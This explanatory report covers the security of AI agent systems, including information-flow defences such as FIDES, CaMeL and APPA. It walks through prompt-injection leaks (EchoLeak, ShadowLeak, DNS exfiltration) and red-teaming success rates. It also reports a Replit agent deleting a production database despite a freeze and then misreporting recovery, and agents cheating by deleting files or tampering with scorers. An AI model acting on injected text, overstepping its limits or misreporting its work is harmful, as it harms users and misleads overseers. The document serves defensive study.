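# Security properties of AI agent systems: confidentiality, integrity, availability and cost control

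## What is an AI agent system, and what does securing one mean?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing and calling tools, such as programs that search a database or send a payment. An AI agent system is that model together with everything that lets it act on someone's behalf: the software around it, the tools, the data it can reach, and the accounts that pay for it all. The field has not settled on a definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, gives a working description much like the one above. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey of 128 papers, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) define agents as hybrids of traditional software and AI models. They note that programmers fix the workflow of traditional software in advance, whereas a model determines an agent's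 next step at run time, depending on the text it has just received.

A company might use an AI agent to handle accounts payable. The agent reads email from suppliers, looks up their contracts and pays their invoices through the company's bank. It can also query a search service that charges for each search. The agent runs on a model whose provider charges for input and output by the token, a unit of text that is either a short word or a piece of a longer one.

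### The agent loop

A morning's work for this agent goes as follows.

1. A clerk in the finance department types a task: process the invoices that came in overnight.
2. The host runtime, the ordinary software that runs the loop, assembles the model's input from the company's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, and the clerk's task.
3. The runtime sends this input to the model provider, whose servers run the model. The output is either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request to run an operation. Here it is a request to fetch new mail.
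4. The runtime dispatches the call to the mail server, which returns the text of an email with an invoice.
5. The runtime appends the call and its result to the earlier input and sends the whole of it to the model again. The next output might be a request for the supplier's contract, and the one after that a request to pay.

The loop ends when the model's output contains a message for the clerk and no tool call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Each new input to the model begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the input and its cost grow as the session goes on.

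The model itself never runs anything. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a documentation page for developers who build on the Claude models, explains that the model emits a request and other software carries it out. That software usually belongs to the developer. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers run the operation and return the result to the model before the developer's application receives a response.

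| Part | Who runs it in the example | What it does | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The model provider | Turns input into a message or a tool call | The company, per token of input and output |
| Host runtime | The company | Assembles input, dispatches tool calls | The company, as ordinary computing cost |
| Tool servers | The company (mail, contracts), its bank (payments), an outside firm (search) | Carry out calls and return results | The company; the search firm charges per query |
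| User | The clerk | Sets the task, reads the outcome | Nobody, apart from the clerk's time |

Many systems connect the runtime to the tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for this purpose.

The right-hand column matters because the provider bills the account whose credentials arrive with the request, whoever wrote the text inside it. The company therefore pays to process a supplier's email, however long, and pays again at each later step where the runtime keeps the email in the input. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that exploits this billing arrangement. An adversary who controls only what one tool returns can raise the victim's bill without holding any of the victim's credentials.

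### Prompt injection

Text from outsiders can do more harm than costing money. Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that makes it follow instructions its user or operator did not give. Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a day after Riley Goodside posted examples. In the first example, a model was given a sentence to translate into French, but the sentence told it to ignore the task, and the model followed that instruction. An attacker can type such text into the system directly or, in indirect injection, leave it in a web page, document or email that the agent will later retrieve. The accounts-payable agent is open to indirect injection by design, because anyone who knows the company's invoice address can put text into the model's input.

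Web programmers know a similar fault as SQL injection, in which text from a form field runs as a database command. They prevent it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that it never interprets the data as a command. The old telephone network had the same kind of fault because it carried voices and control signals on one channel, and callers could whistle commands to the switch. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recounts that the problem lasted until a new signalling system moved the commands to a separate channel in the 1980s. Willison at first hoped for something like parameterised queries for language models, but by April 2023 he thought it extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current designs. The difficulty arises because a model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and nothing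 in that operation separates commands from data, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025.

Developers try to mark the difference by wrapping each part of the input in tags that give its source (system instructions, user, tool result) and training models to give tool results no authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines how models represent those tags internally. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recover the tag from the model's internal activations. Since the passages were the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag. In a short conversation about gardening, the probe scored passages of the model's own reasoning 85% as "reasoning"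 with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the entire conversation was tagged as user text, so the style of the text affected the score more than its tag did. This example comes from one model, gpt-oss-20b, but the pattern is relevant to real attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least role confusion to 70% where it measured the most.

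Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, put a related idea into a theorem. Suppose an ideal observer sees one of the model's internal representations and has to guess whether it came from trusted instructions or from untrusted content, with even odds beforehand. The lowest error rate anyone can reach is

$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \mathrm{TV}\right),$$

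where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the two kinds of representation never overlap and 0 if they have the same distribution. Any overlap leaves some error. At a TV of 0.98, the best possible guess is still wrong 1% of the time. Untrusted text also enters the computation behind a tool call by the same route as trusted text, and no finite amount of training can cover the unlimited number of ways to encode one message. From these three points Pant and his co-authors conclude that no defence inside the model's shared pipeline can guarantee perfect prevention.

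The overlap is certain for raw token vectors, because the word "pay" has the same vector whether it appears in the company's instructions or in a stranger's email. For the deeper representations that drive tool calls, the proof assumes an overlap. The evidence for that assumption comes from published attacks in which meaningless strings of text change what a model does. The theorem rules out only a guarantee and does not estimate how often attacks succeed.

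That rate has fallen substantially. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. It also reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic describes another of its models, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust to date on an external benchmark of indirect injection. A 2% success rate may be tolerable for an agent that summarises newsletters, but it is much less so for a rule like "never pay an account that is not on the supplier's contract", because the attacker can try again tomorrow and target other companies too. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that a check that correctly denies unauthorised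 access 99% of the time leaves the other 1% for an attacker to exploit.

Designers also cannot forbid the model to act on anything it finds in data. An agent that ignores the amount and due date on an invoice is useless, and tool documentation is outside text that has to shape what the agent does. The rule about bank accounts therefore needs an enforcer outside the model. The theorem helps here because it does not apply to systems in which an external policy engine decides on tool calls. *Agentao* (2026), a host runtime, takes this approach. It treats the language model as an unreliable decision-making component that can be manipulated and can misunderstand, and it does not rely on natural-language instructions as a security boundary.

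### Four properties

Computer security traditionally aims to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, and Kim and colleagues apply all three aims to agents.

Confidentiality means that information reaches only those allowed to have it. In an agent system, this covers passwords, keys, the agent's memory and users' private data. Information can leak through channels that are easy to overlook. Suppose a supplier uses an email to get the accounts-payable agent to look up a competitor's contract and copy the agreed price into the reference line of a payment to the supplier. The supplier can then read the competitor's price on its bank statement, even though the agent sent no email.

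Data and actions have integrity when they change only in authorised ways. The accounts-payable agent violates integrity if an email falsely says that a supplier has changed banks and the agent sends a genuine payment to a thief's account. The email doesn't need to contain an injected instruction. Kim and colleagues list false values for financial parameters as a distinct attack under malicious data injection. A defence that looks only for commands hidden in text would miss the false account number.

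*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) sets a more demanding standard, under which everything the agent executes must faithfully reflect what the user intended. This requires tools that behave as described, instructions from the right source, judgement that outsiders have not manipulated, and safe movement of data between steps. None of the existing defences evaluated in the paper covers all four. The standard captures what the clerk wants, but a program cannot check it directly because only the clerk fully knows that intention. Software can exactly enforce a narrower rule, such as "Pay only accounts listed in the contract database", but that rule would still allow a payment to the wrong account if someone had entered that account in the database.

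Availability means that authorised users can use the service when they need it. An attacker can disrupt it, for example with an invoice that traps the agent in an endless loop, and so can an ordinary outage. If the model provider's servers fail on the last working day of the month, the invoices go unpaid and the company owes late fees.

Cost control means that no task, user or attacker can cause more spending than someone with the authority to approve it has approved. For example, an intruder who takes over the paid search service could pad each page of results and suggest that the next page holds the answer. The agent would keep searching and eventually pay the right invoice to the right account, but the company's bill for search and tokens would be many times the usual amount. The payment to the thief also cost the company money, but that payment was a wrong action, whereas here every action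 was of a permitted kind and the company paid for far too many of them.

### Is cost a property of its own?

Kim and colleagues would class the search bill as an availability problem, since their definition of availability includes protection against the draining of tokens and other resources. A good argument for this is that money is a resource much like memory or bandwidth, and an agent that runs out of it stops. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) makes the same argument about a budget for an agent's risky access. An agent under an attacker's influence can use up that budget and block legitimate work, which the paper classes as an availability attack. The survey adds contextual security, not cost, to the traditional three aims. Contextual security requires the material in an agent's input to fit the user's task.

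An attack that runs up costs is hard to classify as a loss of availability if the money does not run out. Zhang and colleagues study denial of wallet, a term from research on pay-as-you-go cloud computing for an attack that makes the victim pay for resources it did not want to use. They describe two outcomes. If the session has a budget, the attacker exhausts it and the task stops, which is a loss of availability. If it has no budget, the agent keeps working and the spending keeps growing. In that case, the accounts-payable agent has leaked nothing, paid everyone correctly and finished on time, so an auditor who checked only confidentiality, integrity and availability would pass it. The harm falls on whoever pays the provider's bill, who may not be the person waiting for the service.

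Measures that improve availability can also conflict with those that control cost. Retrying failed calls or keeping a spare model makes the agent more likely to finish, but both cost money. A hard cap, which stops further spending when the total reaches a set limit, protects the account by interrupting the service. The company has to decide which matters more when the month's budget is nearly spent, and a single "availability" requirement hides that decision. In the search example, the company's configuration permits each call and only the total is too high, so a check on single actions would miss the excess even if it were classed as an integrity failure, as unauthorised spending.

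Cost control is worth listing as a separate security property for systems in which almost every step costs money, even though it becomes an availability problem when the budget runs out.

### The parts that enforce a rule

A rule protecting any of these properties works only if the requests it governs cannot bypass it. A choke point is a place in the architecture that all traffic of a given kind must pass through. The company can create one for payments by having its bank accept orders from only one place. A gateway is a service at a choke point that checks, changes, limits or refuses requests. A broker is a gateway that also holds the credentials and carries out requests for the agent. With a broker, the accounts-payable agent can request payment of an invoice without holding a bank key that it could leak or misuse.

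A reference monitor is a component that checks every access against a policy, that attackers cannot tamper with, and that is small enough for people to verify. The first condition is called complete mediation. The trusted computing base consists of the components that must work correctly for the whole system to be secure. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) includes the operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the reference monitor in this base but excludes the model and most tools. The monitor may consist of several gateways and network proxies, as long as together they check every security-relevant action before it happens.

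The Frontier Model Forum describes the host runtime, which it calls the "harness", as a natural control point because the agent's actions pass through it, though some do not. In Codex, Bolin explains, the sandbox covers only the built-in shell tool, and tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. If the accounts-payable agent used a search tool that runs on the model provider's servers, such as the one Anthropic offers, the company's runtime would normally receive each query only after the search had taken place.

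## How does private data escape through an agent, and what stops it?

A gateway can check whether the accounts-payable agent may look up contracts and whether it may send email. The agent needs both permissions to do its job, but it must not look up one supplier's prices and email them to another. Neither check prevents that, because each request is acceptable on its own. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares access control to a gate, which allows or blocks access to a resource but doesn't control where the information goes afterwards.

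An agent that can read private data and send messages might leak that data because a supplier's email instructed it to, whereas a human clerk with the same permissions would know better. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together make such a theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The attacker places instructions in the untrusted content, and the agent follows them by sending the private data out. This kind of attack fails if any one of the three capabilities is missing.

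The accounts-payable agent has them all and needs each one to process invoices. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request as external communication, even one that only loads an image, because the requested address can contain stolen text. A single tool can supply the whole combination. GitHub's MCP server, for example, could read public issues that an attacker might have written, read private code, and publish proposed changes where the attacker could see them.

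### Documented leaks

Christodorescu and colleagues describe a leak in the ChatGPT app for macOS. A hidden instruction in a web page or document could plant text in Memories, the feature that stores notes about a user for later conversations. From then on, the app sent everything the user discussed to an attacker's server, inside the address of an invisible image. This violated secure information flow, which requires that sensitive information not reach untrusted places. It also violated tamper resistance, because a stranger's text had altered a store that the app trusted. The deployed fix checks web addresses before ChatGPT connects to them, which makes it harder to get data out. Christodorescu and colleagues also propose that a person confirm each new memory, which would address the planted text itself.

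The EchoLeak flaw affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's mail and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*. An outsider sends the employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves that email along with internal documents and puts confidential data into a web address in its answer. The employee's software loads the address automatically, so the data leaves without a click. Reddy and Gujral attribute the leak to a breach of least privilege, because outside content entered the same context as internal files, and to weak control of information flow at the output. The security firm Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before its public disclosure in June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy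 and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection extracting data from a production system, although Willison lists similar exploits going back to April 2023.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent with access to a user's Gmail. A crafted email could make the agent find sensitive messages and visit a URL that contained their contents. The request came from the provider's servers, so a company monitoring only its own browsers and network might not have detected it. For such a company, the flaw was a failure of complete mediation as well as of information flow. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August.

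*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven real attacks on agents, including the ChatGPT memory leak, and finds that every one violated secure information flow. Willison observes that vendors usually respond by blocking the channel the attacker used to send data out. That stops the known attack, but an agent with many tools has many such channels.

### Labels and the rule at the exit

Information-flow control labels data by source and sensitivity, and uses those labels to restrict where the data may go. Dorothy Denning formalised the idea mathematically in 1976. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents in a Microsoft system named FIDES.

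Each piece of data in FIDES has a secrecy label and a trust label. The secrecy label can be a list of the people who may read the data. The trust label records whether an outsider could have tampered with it. When the agent derives something from two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. If the first has readers $R_1$ and trust level $t_1$, and the second has $R_2$ and $t_2$, the result has

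$$R = R_1 \cap R_2, \qquad t = \min(t_1, t_2),$$

where untrusted counts as lower than trusted. Only people on both lists may read the result, and one untrusted input is enough to make it untrusted.

Suppose the company buys from two suppliers, Alder and Birch. Alder sends an email asking whether its invoice has arrived, with a hidden instruction to include Birch's contract price in the reply. The agent reads the email, follows the instruction and looks up Birch's contract.

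| Data | Who may read it | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk's task | Anyone | Trusted |
| Alder's email | Finance department, Alder | Untrusted |
| Birch's contract | Finance department, Birch | Trusted |
| Anything the agent writes after reading all three | Finance department | Untrusted |

Data can leave through an outgoing channel only if every recipient is on its list of readers. Alder is not on the list in the bottom row, so the runtime blocks the reply before it reaches the mail server. The same rule stops the agent from putting the price in the reference line of a payment to Alder, if the developer has treated that line as a channel to the payee. The check uses only labels, so an attacker can't evade it by having the agent paraphrase or encode the price. If Alder had asked for the price in its own contract, it would have been on both lists and the reply could have gone out. The email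 would still be untrusted, but Alder would learn only what it was entitled to know.

Sometimes the company wants to release private data deliberately, such as when Birch agrees that the company may quote Birch's price to Alder. Computer scientists call this declassification, and the danger is that an attacker will trigger it. FIDES can require that only trusted data influenced the decision to send, a condition known as robust declassification. If the clerk types "send Alder the price in Birch's contract" and the agent reads only the contract, the agent may send the message, because the company can assume that a person intended it. Once Alder's email is in the agent's input, the same message needs another kind of approval.

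In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) extend FIDES, but their agent cannot ask for a piece of data to be made public in general. They argue that whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, so the user should approve the particular message. In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) also tie each approval to one exact tool call. The approval does not change any labels, and the agent cannot reuse it for a different recipient.

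FIDES guarantees what Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy, which covers data that travels in the content of a tool call. It does not cover what an outsider can infer from the agent's behaviour. If the agent queries Alder's invoices only when Alder charges more than Birch, Alder can learn from a query that Birch charges less. A stronger property, non-interference, would rule this out, but a monitor cannot check it from a single run because it depends on what an observer would see if the secrets were different. Costa and colleagues also consider it too restrictive. In practice, it would forbid any publicly visible action after a step that might have read a secret.

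### When every output counts as secret

The bottom row of the table applies to everything the agent writes from then on, including a note telling Alder that its invoice has arrived. The note contains no secret, but the runtime cannot verify that. Software can track each variable separately in an ordinary program, but a model processes its whole input together. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that the only safe assumption at present is that a model's output carries the labels of everything the model read.

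The label never becomes less restrictive, because the runtime resends the whole session to the model at each step. After the agent has read ten suppliers' contracts, the finance department may be the only reader on all ten lists, so the agent could no longer write to any supplier. Researchers call this label creep or label explosion.

One remedy is to divide the work among agents, so that a secret in one agent's input does not restrict the others. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this without a language model in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They spread tasks of 20 tool calls over several agents, marked some calls as sensitive, and measured the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. That share fell when they used more agents or gave the sensitive tools to only a few agents.

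The share also depended on how the agents communicated. With five agents and four sensitive calls, sending everything through a central coordinator raised it by about 5 percentage points compared with direct links between agents that needed each other's results. Linking every agent to every other avoids this increase, but the number of links to monitor grows with the square of the number of agents. Even the best arrangement left some calls with a sensitive label they did not need, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need declassification.

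The accounts-payable agent is an easy case because the company could keep the contracts apart by starting a new session for each supplier. That wouldn't work for an agent that compares suppliers' prices, because it has to read the contracts together.

### Keeping restricted data out of the model's input

FIDES lets one agent handle restricted data without always reading it. When a tool returns something with a stricter label than the session has so far, the runtime stores the content and shows the model only a name for it, such as "contract_1". The model can pass that name to another tool, and the runtime fills in the content when it makes the call. The agent could have a separate program compare Birch's contract with an invoice and still be allowed to write to Alder. If it tried to send "contract_1" to Alder, the check would find the contract's own label and block the message.

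When a task requires understanding the stored text, FIDES uses a second model, which has no tools, to answer questions about the text, and stores the answers too. CaMeL, a design known mainly for protecting an agent's choice of actions, makes a similar separation. The main model in FIDES can also open the stored text directly, but the rest of the session then carries a stricter label.

FIDES can limit the second model's answers to a fixed format, such as yes or no, and a policy can allow the main model to act on them. A yes-or-no answer cannot carry an injected instruction, but it protects secrets less well, because ten such answers can distinguish $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible prices. Kravchenko and colleagues make the same point about their own system, in which a fixed format alone does not declassify anything.

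Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack (workplace chat) environments. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent. Once the runtime enforced the label rules, no injections succeeded against any agent, but the rules also blocked legitimate work. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed without an attack.

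| Environment | Basic agent, no rules | Basic agent with label rules | FIDES with label rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered part of the loss everywhere except in travel. Many of the travel tools could safely run on untrusted data, so the rules did not hurt the basic agent's performance, and GPT-4o struggled to work with stored content. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

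The zero came from a test in which Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every data field that any attack in the benchmark used. The result shows that enforcement works when the labels are right, but gives little evidence about whether developers will label data correctly. AgentDojo's attacks are also a weaker test now. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that every model it evaluated resisted all 105 attacks in the Slack environment with no policy in force, and Kravchenko and colleagues left the benchmark out of their evaluation partly because frontier models now resist its attacks unaided.

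In these tests, FIDES hid content only when it was untrusted, never because it was secret. The table therefore also does not show how well hiding content reduces over-labelling for an agent that reads confidential contracts.

### Later designs

Label tracking can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes, but it lets the agent complete more tasks without human approval than if it had to ask before every consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues tested this with their agent, Prudentia, which tells the model what the labels and rules are so that it can plan around them. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without any human approval. FIDES completed 50.1%, and an agent with no labels, which had to ask before each consequential action, completed 24.3%.

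APPA reduces over-labelling by letting the agent read restricted data in a temporary branch of the session. The branch returns a result, and the runtime discards the rest. The main session keeps its old label unless the result has a stricter one. Before a call runs, APPA also works out what label the session would have afterwards. This matters when a single tool call reads a confidential ledger and emails it, because the session's current label would not yet reflect the confidential data. When APPA refuses a call, it lists permitted ways to continue, such as asking a named authority.

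Kravchenko and colleagues, whose corresponding author is at the company Archestra, ran APPA on two benchmarks with three recent models. No attacks succeeded in 1,320 episodes, and agents using APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, depending on the model and test. On the benchmark of corporate workflows, agents under permissive policies completed 90.0% to 92.5% of tasks but let 30.0% to 39.5% of attacks through, so the attacks were effective and APPA stopped them with little loss of completed tasks. Much of APPA's task completion depended on the temporary branches and suggested continuations. With GPT-5.6 Luna, completion fell from 88% to 56.5% without the branches and to 35.0% without the suggestions. APPA also did better than FIDES on this benchmark, but the FIDES policies left out several of the rules that the tasks tested, so the comparison doesn't show which design is better.

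Other researchers try to identify which inputs influenced an output, so that the runtime can drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline* (2026) removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels on AgentDojo with a small open model, but missed a label in 3.9% of episodes. The method lets agents complete more work but makes protection less certain, because a missed label could let a secret leave unchecked.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) shows how much room FIDES-style tracking has to improve. In 140 scenarios where no data had passed from source to output, FIDES-style tracking raised 94 false alarms, while the paper's own tracker, NeuroTaint, raised one. FIDES-style tracking also missed 23 of 40 cases in which data had affected an action only indirectly, a kind of flow that explicit secrecy does not cover. NeuroTaint missed three. But NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in all 14 harmless scenarios where several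 sources overlapped in topic.

Microsoft announced in May that FIDES is available to developers as an experimental part of its Agent Framework (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). In that version, an unlabeled tool counts as trusted and public. If the accounts-payable team forgot to label the contract lookup, the agent could send Birch's price to Alder and every check would pass. Microsoft is considering a stricter default.

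### Following data through a chain of calls

Data can also leak through a series of steps that each look routine. In *AGATE*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give the example of maintenance instructions that tell an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a file into a DNS record, an entry in the internet's public directory of names. The value is actually a password for the company's server, and whoever controls that part of the directory can now read it. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a similar leak in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Hidden text in a code file made the agent read secret keys and send them out in a DNS lookup, using a command that Anthropic had exempted from human approval.

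A broker can prevent this for passwords and keys, but not for a contract price or a customer's address that the agent needs for its task.

AGATE tracks provenance, the record of where each piece of data came from. When the agent reads a file or receives a tool result, AGATE stores fingerprints of short fragments of the text, along with their source. When a later call would send data across a protected boundary, AGATE compares the outgoing fields with those fingerprints and blocks any match that the company's policy forbids, even if the agent has permission to use the tool. In the DNS example, AGATE could detect the password in the outgoing record even though the call itself doesn't look suspicious.

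AGATE's text matching avoids the worst of over-labelling. An agent that has read Birch's contract can still tell Alder that its invoice has arrived, because the note contains no fragment of the contract. But AGATE depends on recognisable text, so rewording or translation can defeat the match. In one recorded run, AGATE refused a request but let it through after the agent rewrote the parameters. Labels would still have blocked such a request, because they do not depend on wording.

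Matching text also blocks legitimate work, since much of what an agent does is copy information. In six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, AGATE refused at least one call. Of the eight refusals, five blocked legitimate reuse of a file's contents, two came from mistaken matches on file names, and only one correctly applied the policy. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many tasks failed as a result. They also did not isolate how many leaks the tracking prevents, because the platform where AGATE could block calls differed in other ways from the one where it could only record them.

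AGATE also saves an agent's writes to protected long-term memory files as drafts until an operator approves them. In the ChatGPT case, that would have given an operator a chance to see the planted instruction before it reached later conversations. The safeguard covers only the ordinary tools for writing and editing files, so an agent that can change the same files through shell commands needs a separate control on those commands.

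## How is an agent led to take the wrong action, and what stops it?

The rules that keep Alder from seeing Birch's contract price do not stop the accounts-payable agent from paying Alder twice, or from paying a thief who poses as Alder. If the agent makes either payment, an outsider may have hijacked it, a user may have used the agent's authority to do something the user is not permitted to do, or the model may have made a mistake. A remedy for one of these causes often does not prevent the others.

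### Hijacking, borrowed authority and plain error

A successful prompt injection hijacks the agent. For example, a supplier's email contains hidden text asking for a second payment, and the agent makes the payment.

Borrowed authority involves someone who may use the agent but is not allowed to take the action themselves. Suppose a finance trainee may ask the agent questions but may not order payments. The trainee asks the agent to pay an invoice, and the bank accepts the order because it checks only the agent's credentials. Computer scientists call an agent in this position a confused deputy, a term from Norm Hardy's 1988 account of a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote it.

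Many hijackings also rely on the agent's authority, since the stranger who wrote the email could not order a payment either. Training a model to ignore strangers doesn't stop the trainee, though, because the trainee is a legitimate user. On every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better. But in agent tests without the safeguards used in production, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated.

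An agent can take the wrong action by mistake, without an attacker. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with the coding agent from Replit, whose software lets people create programs by describing them. By his account, he had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent still ran a command that wiped the production database, which held the app's live records, and then wrongly told him that he could not restore it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. This separation protects the live data even if the model ignores instructions, because an agent working on the code can no longer reach the production database.

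The security firm Gray Swan tests for a related fault, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Those rates also include other kinds of cheating, such as tampering with the program that scores the task.

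### How often attackers succeed

Much of the public evidence on hijacking comes from a competition hosted by Gray Swan and sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, helped analyse the data, as its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* explains.

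*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 test scenarios. In each, the agent had a harmless task, such as checking for urgent email, and the attacker could insert an attack in one place in the material the agent would read. Eighteen scenarios involved tools for work such as shopping or finance, 15 involved coding, and eight involved operating a computer through its screen. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew which action they had to trigger. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took that action and its final message gave the user no sign of it.

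The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3.2%. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes an earlier, separate competition in which 1.8 million attacks on 22 models produced over 60,000 policy violations, a similar share.

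The rates leave out most hijackings that the agent disclosed. About 16% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the harmful action, and roughly half of those stayed hidden. For a payment, the 16% is more relevant, because the money is gone even if the agent mentions it afterwards. But participants knew far more than a supplier would about the agent's conversation and tools. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve in a single turn, not as a forecast of real-world attacks.

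Attacks that succeeded against a strong model also tended to work on other models. Dziemian and colleagues reran 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5, which then worked 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models. None of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks covered 21 scenarios and nine models. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training models to resist attacks is not enough and that agents also need defences in their architecture.

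Newer models still fail some of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports average success rates of 2.94% to 3.77% for indirect injection against the three GPT-5.6 models, compared with about 0.05% for direct attacks on one of them. In Gray Swan's public challenge of November 2026, the share of attempts that broke a model ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. These challenges collect several kinds of attack, so the figures may cover more than hijacking.

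Attackers are much more likely to succeed if they can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test in which very strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time, so some targets must be much harder than others.

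Willison (2026) describes a less formal test, in which people sent 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Opus 4.6 and failed to extract a secret. Willison took this as a sign that the labs' training works, but still advised against using such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage. For example, a bank transfer to a thief often can't be reversed.

### Fixing the plan before reading the mail

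A defence outside the model has to be judged on both how often attacks succeed and how often the agent still completes its tasks. *MetaPermit* (2026) points out that a defence that prevents the agent from acting at all also has a low attack success rate.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), has the agent decide what to do before it reads anything an outsider wrote.

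1. A planning model receives the clerk's task and descriptions of the tools, but no email.
2. It writes a short program for the whole task. The program fetches the new mail, takes the supplier's name, invoice number and amount from each invoice, looks up the supplier's contract, and pays the account named there.
3. An interpreter runs the program. When a line requires understanding an email, a second model with no tools, like the one in FIDES, returns only the requested values.
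4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from, and checks the company's policy before each tool call.

Hidden text in an email cannot add a payment, because the program is complete before any model reads the email. The text can still make the model that reads the email return a false amount. Completing the program first therefore protects the choice of actions but not the values used in them, so the policy check has to cover those values.

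CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an agent without a defence. Planning in advance works well for invoices, because the steps are the same every time, but poorly for a request like "do whatever Birch's email asks", because the agent cannot know the steps until it has read the email.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent hands work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and Bartsch (2026) built an attack that succeeded even though every agent in the system ran CaMeL. The first agent passed on text from an outsider, and the next agent treated the whole message as a trusted task. Their remedy, Multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, so the receiving agent can still identify which text came from outside.

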